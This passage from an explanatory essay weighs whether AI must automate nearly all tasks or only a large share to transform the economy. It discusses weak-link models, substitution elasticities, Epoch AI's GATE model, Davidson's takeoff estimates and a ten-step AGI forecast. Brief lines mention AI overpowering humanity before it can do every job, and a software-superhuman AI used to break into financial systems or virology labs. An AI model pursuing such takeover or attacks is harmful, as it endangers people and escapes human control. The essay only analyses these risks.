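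However, the table is a problem for the strict view that nearly all tasks are needed. Output that is 10 or 100 times higher would surely be transformative, and in the table it occurs while people still do a tenth of the tasks. The strict view therefore needs another assumption besides weak links, most obviously that workers can't move so easily to the remaining tasks. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, assumes, like the table, that they can all move at once, and its documentation notes that slower movement would tighten the bottlenecks. If nobody moves, output rises only by a factor of [1/(1 − *f*)]^(σ/(1 − σ)). Automating 90% of tasks then raises output tenfold instead of a hundredfold when the elasticity is 0.5, and 2.7-fold instead of 27-fold when it is 0.3. With no substitution, output doesn't rise at all, and the strict view is exactly right. Real economies lie somewhere between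 free movement and none, since an accountant can retrain as a nurse, but that takes time.

Unlimited output is also a generous assumption, because a task may stay slow even after machines take it over, as Aghion and colleagues point out. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient and face thermodynamic limits that would also apply to a superintelligent machine. Growth is constrained, in their words, by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", which may include work that people no longer do.

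### What past automation suggests

Machines have been taking over work since the industrial revolution, yet American economic growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Desktop computers now have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but their users still have to decide what to calculate and are not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether anyone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become would have predicted another half-century of 2% growth.

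In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The share of tasks that people do falls towards zero, but growth stays steady and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they still do are weak links, both essential and scarce.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that machines in the United States have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. They also estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving at their actual rate, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of output that more labour and capital can't account for) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. On this estimate, most of the growth depended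 on automating more tasks, and improving machines at the tasks they already did would have added little.

This is good evidence that breadth matters, if the measurements are right. There are no official statistics on when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each period. They call the measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in the private business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the finding disappears.

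Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much unlimited productivity in part of today's economy would raise output. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If everything that software does became free and unlimited, output would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less with the 0.3 that they prefer. If the same happened to cognitive work earning a third of all income, output would rise by just under a fifth. These calculations hold everyone else's work fixed. In the simpler model used for the table, where all the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, automating a third of the work would raise output by 78%.

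Jones and Tonetti's projections depend on whether machines can eventually do everything. If a few per cent of tasks always need people, such as calming a patient with dementia or running a kindergarten class, growth in income per person eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. When machines improve at the historical pace of American business as a whole, the two cases look alike for about 75 years, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

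If machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in the model approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks must stay with people, so the explosion depends on automating the last tasks that limit output. But 10% growth would already be about five times the long-run rate, and in this scenario people still do part of the work when growth reaches that level.

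Some critics accept this framework but dispute the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. They disagree about how soon AI can do the remaining tasks, and someone who thinks all tasks are needed could take either side.

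### The last task in a job

Weak links also exist inside a single job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks whose qualities multiply, as in Kremer's theory. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

If a machine takes over one of a job's four tasks and does it exactly as well as the worker did, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three. Output then rises to about 2.4 times its previous level (4/3 cubed). A machine only half as good as the worker would still raise output by nearly a fifth. The model overstates these gains because it puts no limit on how much extra time improves the work, but the direction is plausible. Partial automation can make the remaining human work more valuable and raise wages. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that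 indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the share of a job's tasks that AI could affect, overstate how many people will lose their jobs.

In the same model, firms gain most from automating the last task. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, supposes that automating a task costs 10 million dollars. A firm that spends this while 19 other tasks still need a person must keep paying the wage, but a firm that automates the only remaining task saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about lorry drivers, whose job consists mostly of driving, than about management consultants, who do many different things. One of Imas's readers concluded that workers in complex jobs will become more and more valuable until their firms replace them almost overnight. If that is right, a slow effect on employment so far is poor evidence that the effect will stay slow.

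### The hardest problems

Arjun Ramani, a journalist at *The Economist*, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, extend the argument beyond economics in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023). They mainly argue that AI's hardest problems limit its effect on the world. They define transformative AI as raising growth in income per person well above 3% a year, which no leading economy has sustained, and they expect AI to resemble the internet or perhaps the steam engine.

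They illustrate the point with an economy that produces only opinion articles and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster and leaves construction unchanged, they say, the economy may only double in size. That doubling matches the table's figure for automating half the tasks with no substitution, which applies here because articles can't replace buildings. They apply the same reasoning to research, where scientists would still have to move fluids between test tubes by hand if an AI system only summarised papers.

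Ramani and Wang then list what they think will stay hard to automate. AI was much worse at handling objects than at handling language. Much expert knowledge has never been written down, and some experts, such as master chefs, may be unable to explain what they do. Laws and institutions can also keep people in tasks that machines could do. The technology to at least partly replace London Underground drivers has existed for decades, yet the drivers remain and earn close to twice the national median wage. Regulation and physical work both slow progress in housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which together make up more than a third of the American economy. Finally, people may want some services because another person provides them. Computers have long beaten every human at chess, but audiences still follow human players.

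Ramani and Wang argue that these obstacles add up, because clearing only some of them may not be enough. This is the same reasoning as the last-task calculation, and it needs the same caution, since a single advance might clear several obstacles together. Some of their technical evidence is also out of date. They quoted a forecast from the time that counted driverless vehicles among AI's comprehensive failures, but Imas reports that companies such as Aurora Innovation now run driverless lorries commercially on certain routes. Their points about social obstacles are less out of date, because better AI doesn't directly remove those obstacles.

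They respond briefly to the case for automating research, arguing that many of the same obstacles stand in the way of automating AI research, so building an intelligence that can solve every other problem may require solving those problems first. This is persuasive for research that needs laboratories, but less so for AI research, which takes place mostly on computers and doesn't need robots or planning permission for most of its steps.

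### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give more weight to the time that firms and institutions need to adopt a technology, which they consider the main limit on technologies such as AI. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to raise growth gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They think that AI may eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines now do most physical work, and that people will still have plenty to do, including controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. They expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

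People who think nearly all tasks are needed also distrust the tests that suggest otherwise. An AI system can outscore experts at fixing isolated software bugs but still be unable to replace a software engineer, because the test leaves out much of the job. This is a weak-link argument about measurement, since it implies that developers tend to measure the tasks that are easiest to automate.

In the same month, a group including Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected transformative AI soonest of the forecasters in the 2023 dialogue, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. The two sets of authors seemed to hold opposite views, but in November 2025 they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which showed a surprising amount of agreement.

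They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well and more cheaply. Until then, people whose task AI takes over can usually switch to another. When AI automates part of AI research, something else becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up, but not dramatically. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within ten years, because such systems could move to new tasks as well as people can.

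The table's arithmetic depends on the same ability to switch tasks. As long as only people can move to the tasks that are left, each wave of automation makes the remaining human work more valuable. Once machines can move to those tasks too, people no longer have work that only they can do, and the weak links disappear.

The two groups still disagree, mostly about how and when that point will arrive. Kapoor and colleagues give median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI from the three *AI 2027* authors who signed. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from real-world use, which would limit how fast it could learn.

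*AI 2027* predicts enormous change soon, so its agreement is a real concession to the view that nearly all tasks are needed. But the concession is limited, because *AI 2027* still predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. The agreement also comes with an added note that AI might stop being normal somewhat before it can do everything, especially if the final stretch takes a long time.

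### How easily tasks replace one another

The case for weak links depends heavily on the elasticity. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation for a third of the economy, unlimited cognitive work raises output by 14% if the elasticity is 0.25, by 50% if it is 0.5 and more than threefold if it is 0.75. If it is exactly 1, output can rise without limit, and Aghion and colleagues show that a singularity can then occur before machines do everything.

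There are good reasons to think the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. Aghion and colleagues point out that if it were above 1, accumulating machines would make growth explode even without further automation, and growth hasn't exploded. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital that run from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, since part of the substitution that economists observe comes from firms switching a task from people to machines.

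Forethought objected that such estimates come from small changes in the mix of labour and capital. Computers allow a test with a very large change. Jones and Tonetti report that as computing power grew enormously, the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as expected if the elasticity is below 1.

But computers' share of income has fallen surprisingly little. If the elasticity were 0.3 and computers had kept doing the same tasks, a thousandfold rise in computing relative to total output would have cut their share to about a ten-millionth of what it was. Jones and Tonetti can reply that computers kept taking on new tasks, which restored most of the share, while an optimist can reply that the elasticity is close to 1. The income share alone doesn't show who is right. In either case, people found new uses for cheap computing quickly enough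 for it to keep most of its share of income, and growth still didn't accelerate.

### Ways around a missing task

A list of tasks describes how people produce things now, but an economy with very cheap AI might produce them differently. Travellers used to telephone a travel agent to book a flight. Airlines then built booking websites, which made most of the agent's work unnecessary without automating the phone call. Similarly, Imas describes warehouses that some firms designed from the start for machines and that run around the clock with few people. A forecaster who asked whether robots could do each existing warehouse job would have overestimated how hard it was to automate a warehouse.

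Jones and Tonetti partly allow for this by defining tasks broadly, so that "till the soil" stays the same task whether a farmer uses a hoe, an ox or a satellite-guided tractor. When tasks are this broad, a missing skill matters only if every procedure for the task requires it, so there may be far fewer true weak links than a list of job duties suggests.

Firms can also gain by giving AI a step that a person would do better, if AI already does the steps on either side. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds this in a model of production as a sequence of required steps. The reason is presumably that handing work back and forth is costly. The paper's data fit this pattern, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. AI may therefore spread along a process before it matches people at every step.

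Some weak links are hard to work around. A clinical trial takes time because a drug takes time to act, whoever runs it. New technology also creates tasks. Ramani and Wang quote the example of a resident who uses AI to write a 1,000-page objection to a building project, which somebody then has to answer. Workarounds weaken the claim that AI must learn every task people now do, but they don't remove the need to handle every step a process really requires.

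### Whether the rest of the economy is needed

The formula for output includes everything that people value, from steel to kindergartens, so a slow-growing sector holds down the total even if no other sector depends on it. Steelmaking needs electricity, so steelworks can't expand if power stations can't, but it can grow without any growth in professional sport. If machines could run mines, power stations, chip factories and the factories that build more machines, that part of the economy could grow very quickly while teachers and athletes worked as before.

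Measured growth might then stay modest, because people would spend most of their money on what remained scarce. Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform broad sectors of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if cost disease kept total growth slow. Mechanisation, for example, changed rural life even though farming is now a small share of the economy. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work are mostly services of this kind, which limit what people can enjoy more than what machines can make. Automating industry would still require automating a great many tasks, including difficult physical ones, so this objection reduces the number of required tasks, but not to one.

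It applies with more force to changes other than economic growth. Kokotajlo expects that AI could overpower humanity before it could do every job, which assumes that it wouldn't need the people whose jobs it couldn't do. Jones argues that weak links will slow the economic benefits of AI, but thinks they may bring the dangers forward. An attacker needs to break only one link, whereas production needs them all to hold. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering and little else might add a few per cent to output, but someone could still use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

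## The case that a large share of tasks is enough

The main defenders of the large-share view are Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked together at Epoch AI. They expect transformation to come from AI taking over work across most of the economy, not from any single decisive capability. In the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that an intelligence explosion was plausible but were convinced that the economy would eventually double every year or two. By then they had founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the view.

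People who share this view can disagree about timing. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to drive substantial economic growth in 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expected it in 10 to 15 years.

### Research or everything else

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Barnett argue against putting research first. They accept that automating all research and development, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. That would more than double the long-run American rate, so they don't really deny that automating research alone could be enough. They claim that broad automation would be worth more and come sooner.

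The argument starts with what research has contributed so far. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Roughly half of that came from giving workers more and better equipment. Privately funded research contributed about 0.2 percentage points and publicly funded research about the same, so together they account for about a fifth of the total. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

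Erdil and Barnett also estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more research. At those rates, ten times as much labour would quadruple output, while ten times as much research would raise it by about a third. Research would have only half the effect of labour even if it accounted for all growth in total factor productivity, as some economists assume.

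These figures are for equal percentage increases, which favours labour. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a given number of AI workers would enlarge the research workforce by a much larger percentage. If research has a fifth of the effect per 1% but costs a twentieth as much to expand by 1%, an extra dollar of research labour eventually adds about four times as much output as an extra dollar of other labour. Erdil and Barnett reply that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that pays for it, so companies have more reason to use AI for ordinary work.

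Their argument about timing rests on what researchers do. They list 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for six of them, but for only one of the five most important. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or running long studies. An AI system that could do all 14 tasks could already do most other jobs, so they expect a "general automation explosion" in which AI displaces workers in many industries before it takes over research. Barnett and Besiroglu had earlier built the Direct Approach around research as the transformative task, so this was a marked change of emphasis for Barnett.

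The forum post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* replies that AI research may be among the first jobs to be automated. AI researchers earn so much that replacing them would pay even if AI workers were expensive to run. AI companies understand the work and have years of their own records to train on, and few rules require a person to do it. Mistakes also matter less than in surgery, because a researcher can discard the bad ideas and keep the best one. The post adds that governments may want AI in chip design and weapons before shops, and that Erdil and Barnett overlook a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips. A reader of the forum copy of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argued that paying AI researchers to automate one narrow task is a waste if they could be building 100,000 artificial researchers instead.

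These are good reasons for companies to *try* to automate AI research early, but weaker evidence that AI will manage every step of it early. However, the medical scientist is a poor guide to AI research because AI research doesn't involve handling tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett's ordering is most convincing for laboratory science.

### How large a share

A tenfold rise in output is a reasonable benchmark for a transformation, since the world economy would take 78 years to grow that much at 3% a year. In the weak-link model, if the elasticity is 0.5 and workers can move freely between tasks, automating a share *f* of tasks multiplies output by 1/(1 − *f*)². AI would then have to automate 68% of tasks to raise output tenfold. If tasks can't replace one another at all, it would have to automate 90%.

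The same model gives the share for cases in which nobody changes task:

| Elasticity between tasks | Share needed if all freed workers move | Share needed if nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 99.5% |
| 0 | 90% | 100% |

If workers can move, the large-share view holds in every row, and people still do between a tenth and a third of the tasks when output has risen tenfold. If they can't move and the elasticity is 0.3 or lower, the result practically matches the view that all tasks are needed.

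All these figures are based on the assumption that AI does unlimited amounts of each task it takes over. A large share of tasks is therefore enough only if there are also enough chips to run the AI. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, point out that if AI added only nine times the human input to each task, even full automation would raise output no more than tenfold. They estimated that all the computers in the world at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, compared with a human labour force of about 3.6 billion.

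### A higher level or faster growth

Economists distinguish a level effect, which raises output once, from a growth effect, which raises the rate at which output keeps growing. If AI took over 68% of tasks and then stopped, the tenfold rise in output would be a level effect. It would add about 12% a year to growth if spread over 20 years, but less than 3% a year if spread over 80. Afterwards, growth would fall back to roughly its old rate.

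Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output rises to at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. A tenfold rise meets that standard only if it takes less than about nine years. A slower rise could still transform how people live, but the statistics would not show explosive growth.

A growth effect needs a feedback loop, and Erdil and Besiroglu find one in the supply of workers. An economy can spend its output on more machines, but it can't buy more people. If AI can replace workers, the economy can buy AI workers, who produce more output to spend on still more AI workers. Doubling both machines and workers should roughly double output. Spending on research also improves technology, though with diminishing returns. Doubling all these inputs therefore more than doubles output, so growth speeds up until something else runs short, such as land or energy.

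They calculate that growth could be explosive even without better technology if the hardware for one AI worker cost about $15,000 and society invested at least a fifth of its output. That cost is based on a central estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. With an estimate ten times higher, they say, explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices of the time.

As in Jones and Tonetti's projections, growth keeps accelerating only if AI can replace labour in nearly all tasks. Automating a large share of tasks is therefore enough for a very large rise in output, but not for growth that stays high indefinitely. The industrial revolution brought both, so whether a one-off tenfold rise in output would be comparable depends on whether the size of the rise matters more than sustained growth.

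### Tasks that resist automation

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, laws that require a person, AI that is too unreliable to leave unsupervised, and customers who prefer a human all leave some share of tasks with people. They think 5% to 10% is a realistic share for tasks that people would value only if a person did them. With that share and an elasticity of 0.7, output could still rise a thousandfold or more. Output still rises eightfold in a case they consider pessimistic, where 25% of tasks stay with people and the elasticity is one-third.

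They take their elasticities from studies of labour and capital, whose estimates range from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, slightly below the pessimistic case, but this would still give a roughly sevenfold rise if a quarter of tasks were left to people and workers could move freely. The choice of elasticity changes the size of the rise enormously, but the rise isn't small in any of these cases.

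Delay is a more serious objection. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if output rose 10,000-fold evenly over 80 years, it would grow about 12% a year, which isn't explosive. They think a delay that long is implausible. The highest estimate they have seen seriously proposed is that AI that can do everything will need ten billion times as much training compute as AI that first noticeably affects the economy. They expect developers to take at most 30 to 40 years to close even that gap.

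However, growth stays below 30% a year if a 10,000-fold rise takes more than 35 years, which falls within that range, or if a hundredfold rise takes more than 18. So the delay needed to prevent explosive growth is much shorter than 80 years, and the case against it depends more on their other argument, that the last tasks matter most.

Suppose AI takes over 1% of the original tasks each year, with an elasticity of 0.5, free movement of workers and unlimited output on automated tasks. Automation then adds about 2% to output in the first year, 4% in the year after the halfway point and 11% in the year after AI has taken over 80% of tasks. The annual increase passes 30% only after AI has taken over 92% of tasks. Delay can therefore prevent explosive growth only if automation slows down towards the end or some tasks stay with people for good. Yet output in this example is already ten times higher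 after 69 years, when automation is adding less than 7% a year, so the transformation comes more than two decades before explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. If AI that can do most or all tasks arrives, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They call their argument from partial automation less robust than their argument from an expanding supply of AI workers.

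### Automation that pays for itself

The calculations so far take the pace of automation as given. *GATE*, Epoch AI's model from March 2025, derives it from investment, in a loop with four stages:

1. **Computing power.** Society invests in chips, in better chip designs and in more efficient AI software. Together these determine "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the software. Expanding the supply of chips very quickly costs extra.
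2. **Share of tasks automated.** AI trained with more effective compute can do more tasks. The default settings start with 10% of tasks automated and reach 100% at about 10^36.5 operations. Over the last six orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase adds roughly 15 percentage points.
3. **Output.** Compute that isn't needed for training runs "digital workers" on the automated tasks, and the hardest tasks need about a billion times as much compute as the easiest. Output depends on these workers, on people and on ordinary capital, with weak links between tasks.
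4. **Reinvestment.** An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and further investment in capital, chips and AI, and the loop starts again.

The model leaves out any effect of AI on other technology, so its growth comes from a larger supply of labour, as in Erdil and Barnett's account, rather than from new inventions.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70%. Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: investors who are unsure how far automation can go, AI developers who capture only part of the benefits of their research, and workers who can't switch tasks. With 40% of tasks automated, growth still reached 12% a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, and it became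 explosive near full automation.

Automating 30% of tasks can't sustain 20% growth by itself. With GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6 and a fixed stock of capital, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks would raise output once, by about 80%. At 20% growth a year, output rises that much in a little over three years. The high growth rate therefore depends on AI quickly automating more tasks, which depends on how much the planner invests.

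In the default run, the planner's best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 50 times the size of OpenAI's Stargate plan, and the economy grew by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth figure extremely unlikely and can't fully explain the gap between modelled and actual investment. Epoch AI says the results are not its forecasts and recommends using them only to understand the general dynamics. The more robust finding is that growth can accelerate well before full automation, even with strong obstacles. The shares of automated tasks at which growth passes 20% or 30% depend on a level of investment that nobody has come near.

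GATE lists several bottlenecks that its model leaves out. Developers might run short of training data, especially for physical tasks, where data is expensive to collect. Digital workers in the model can replace people in every job without needing robots. The model also omits regulations that reserve work for people, electricity shortages, and dominant companies that might hold back their best systems. Potlogea and Ho add that sceptics object to the lack of any account of how slowly firms adopt new technology. Other omissions make the model too cautious, notably AI's effect on other technologies and the possibility of a software intelligence explosion.

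### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote both Forethought studies of software returns, had built a similar model two years earlier. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), he estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. Cognitive tasks include the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber working out where a leak is, but not the physical work.

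Davidson guesses that doing all cognitive tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20% of them, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. With his best-guess inputs, human investment alone would take AI from 20% to all of these tasks in about 12 years. Letting AI automate part of AI research and of the wider economy cuts this to five years. When he also allows for uncertainty about the inputs, including the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work, the median falls to about three years. In this model, broad automation and the automation of AI research speed each other up, so the two views are less opposed than Erdil and Barnett's title suggests.

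His choice of starting point also indicates where he would put the threshold for transformation. He considers 5% of tasks too low because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might account for that much. He rejects 50% as too high because AI might already be having a roughly transformative effect by then. In his model, automating half of all tasks doubles output if AI only matches what people would have produced on each task, and raises it eightfold if AI does unlimited amounts of each. A tenfold rise requires automating 90% of tasks in the first case and 54% in the second.

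Davidson's best guess is that the crossing takes three years, with a 10% chance that it takes less than about four months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 20 years. If it takes three years, AI becomes able to do a large share of cognitive tasks at most three years before it can do all of them, so the choice between the two views hardly affects the date of transformative AI. If it takes 20 years, AI could transform the economy many years before it can do every cognitive task.

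## Whether the tasks would be automated together

The five-task example gave a 97% chance that AI could do at least one task and a 3% chance that it could do all five, because it assumed that the tasks were independent. In practice, whatever helps AI with one task often helps with others.

Suppose that all five tasks depend partly on whether researchers find a way for AI to learn new skills quickly, and that there is an even chance they will. AI has a 90% chance of mastering each task by the chosen year if they succeed and a 10% chance if they fail. Each task alone still has a 50% chance. But AI now has a 59% chance of mastering all five if researchers succeed and almost no chance if they fail, which averages to 30%. Its chance of mastering at least one is almost 100% if they succeed and 41% if they fail, which averages to 70%.

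| Relation between the tasks | At least one | All five | Some but not all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 97% | 3% | 94% |
| Shared cause | 70% | 30% | 41% |
| Always together | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The one-is-enough and all-are-needed views disagree only in the cases counted in the last column, so a shared cause removes more than half of the disagreement.

A shared cause does less to raise the chance of automating every task when the list is long. With 50 tasks instead of five, the chance that AI can do all of them falls below 0.3%, because even in the good case it almost always fails at one or more. AI would need about a 99% chance of automating each task in the good case to bring the chance for all 50 back to 30%.

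The dates when tasks are automated can also be correlated but far apart. If AI always learned plumbing exactly 15 years after bookkeeping, a forecaster who knew one date would know the other, but 15 years would still separate them. The dispute therefore shrinks only if the tasks' automation has common causes and the tasks are also fairly close in difficulty.

### Multiplying ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, show how low a forecast can go when many things must all happen. They wrote the essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy and used its definition of AGI, which is roughly AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took this to mean systems already at work on a large scale, so they adopted the all-are-needed view by definition. Their ten steps are conditions for that outcome,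 and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Companies massively expand production of chips and power | 46% |
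| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The five steps about technology multiply to about 1%, and the five possible derailments reduce that by about three-fifths.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid even when the steps depend on one another. In the shared-cause example, AI has a 50% chance of mastering the first task but an 82% chance of mastering the second once it has mastered the first, because the first success is evidence that the good case holds. The chances for the other three, each assuming success on the earlier tasks, are 89%, 90% and 90%. The five chances multiply to the correct answer, 30%. A forecaster who left all five at 50% would get 3%. The method's accuracy therefore depends on how well the forecaster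 can imagine a world in which the earlier steps have already succeeded.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they defend their estimate on two counts. They say they haven't neglected parallel paths, because their steps don't assume any particular algorithm or design; their only strong assumption is that AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductor chips from expensive factories. They also say their probabilities are properly conditional. They assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than we do today, but they think it would also face more regulation and a higher risk of war. Success at one step can therefore make another less likely, so dependence between steps doesn't always raise the combined probability.

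Readers who replied to the essay online were not satisfied. One suspected it of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough stages, because they hesitate to give any stage a probability near 100%, don't raise the later probabilities enough after assuming the earlier successes, and overlook routes that skip a stage. In one of his two examples, Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him very poor odds before he won it. Another reader thought two examples were too few to establish a fallacy, especially since nobody can yet check the second, which was about whether cryonics will work.

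With ten stages, small errors in the probability assigned to each one greatly change the overall probability. An average of 58% per stage gives an overall probability of about 0.4%, 79% gives about 10%, and 93% gives about 50%.

A different objection seems stronger: several steps are really quantities that can make up for one another.

A student who needs an above-average total over five exams can score below average in some of them, so the chance is about 1 in 2 rather than 1 in 32. Similarly, more efficient algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and cleverer AI can make up for clumsier robots. Sanders replied that their estimates for cost and chip production already covered a wide range of computing needs. That answers the objection for cost and chip production, but not for robots.

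Sanders agreed with his main critic that they differed most over how fast AI would improve itself. He also said that he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities for a looser milestone, such as AI that more than doubled world output. Their 0.4% is therefore not an estimate of the probability of transformative AI as Karnofsky defines it.

### Which steps AI has overtaken

For work on computers, the software steps now look much too pessimistic. The 16% for cost was based on an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second and an expectation that hardware would improve no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Each day, the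 agents worked about 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, so they cost roughly $50 an hour. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Having agents do an hour's worth of human work on those tasks therefore probably already costs less than $25.

On harder research, AI can lose its cost advantage over people as budgets grow. METR compared AI and human spending on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, as described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models stopped being cheaper than people at budgets between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, though newer models may do better.

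The 40% for fast learning reflected a worry that AI would have to learn many skills slowly, from one real experience at a time. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has since brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that the method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. AI has largely passed this step for work that a computer can check, but not for other work.

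Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that AI would greatly speed up hardware progress. On AI research, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

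The step for chips and power depends on how much computation AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it would be easy if the world needed 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion, so AI that needs less computation makes this step more likely too. Robots and the derailments remain open questions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported and President Trump opposed.

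Raising the first three steps to 90% each and leaving the others unchanged gives an overall probability of about 8%, nearly 20 times the original figure. Also raising chips and power to 80% gives 13%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from robots, regulation and war, which better software doesn't remove directly.

### One general system or many services

Whether tasks would be automated together depends partly on how developers build AI. If one system learns most tasks, an improvement to that system helps with all of them, so the first and last of these tasks should be automated fairly close together in time.

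The engineer Eric Drexler has described an alternative called comprehensive AI services. Developers would build many systems, each for a bounded job such as translating documents or designing circuits, instead of one that does everything. Each service would need its own data, tests and customers, so some could arrive years after others. But Drexler expects some services to automate the development of new ones, and progress in the services that do this would speed up all the rest.

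To build today's leading models, developers first train one general model on an enormous amount of text, which improves it on many tasks at once. They then use reinforcement learning on particular kinds of task, which improves it more on tasks whose results are easy to check.

### Time horizons

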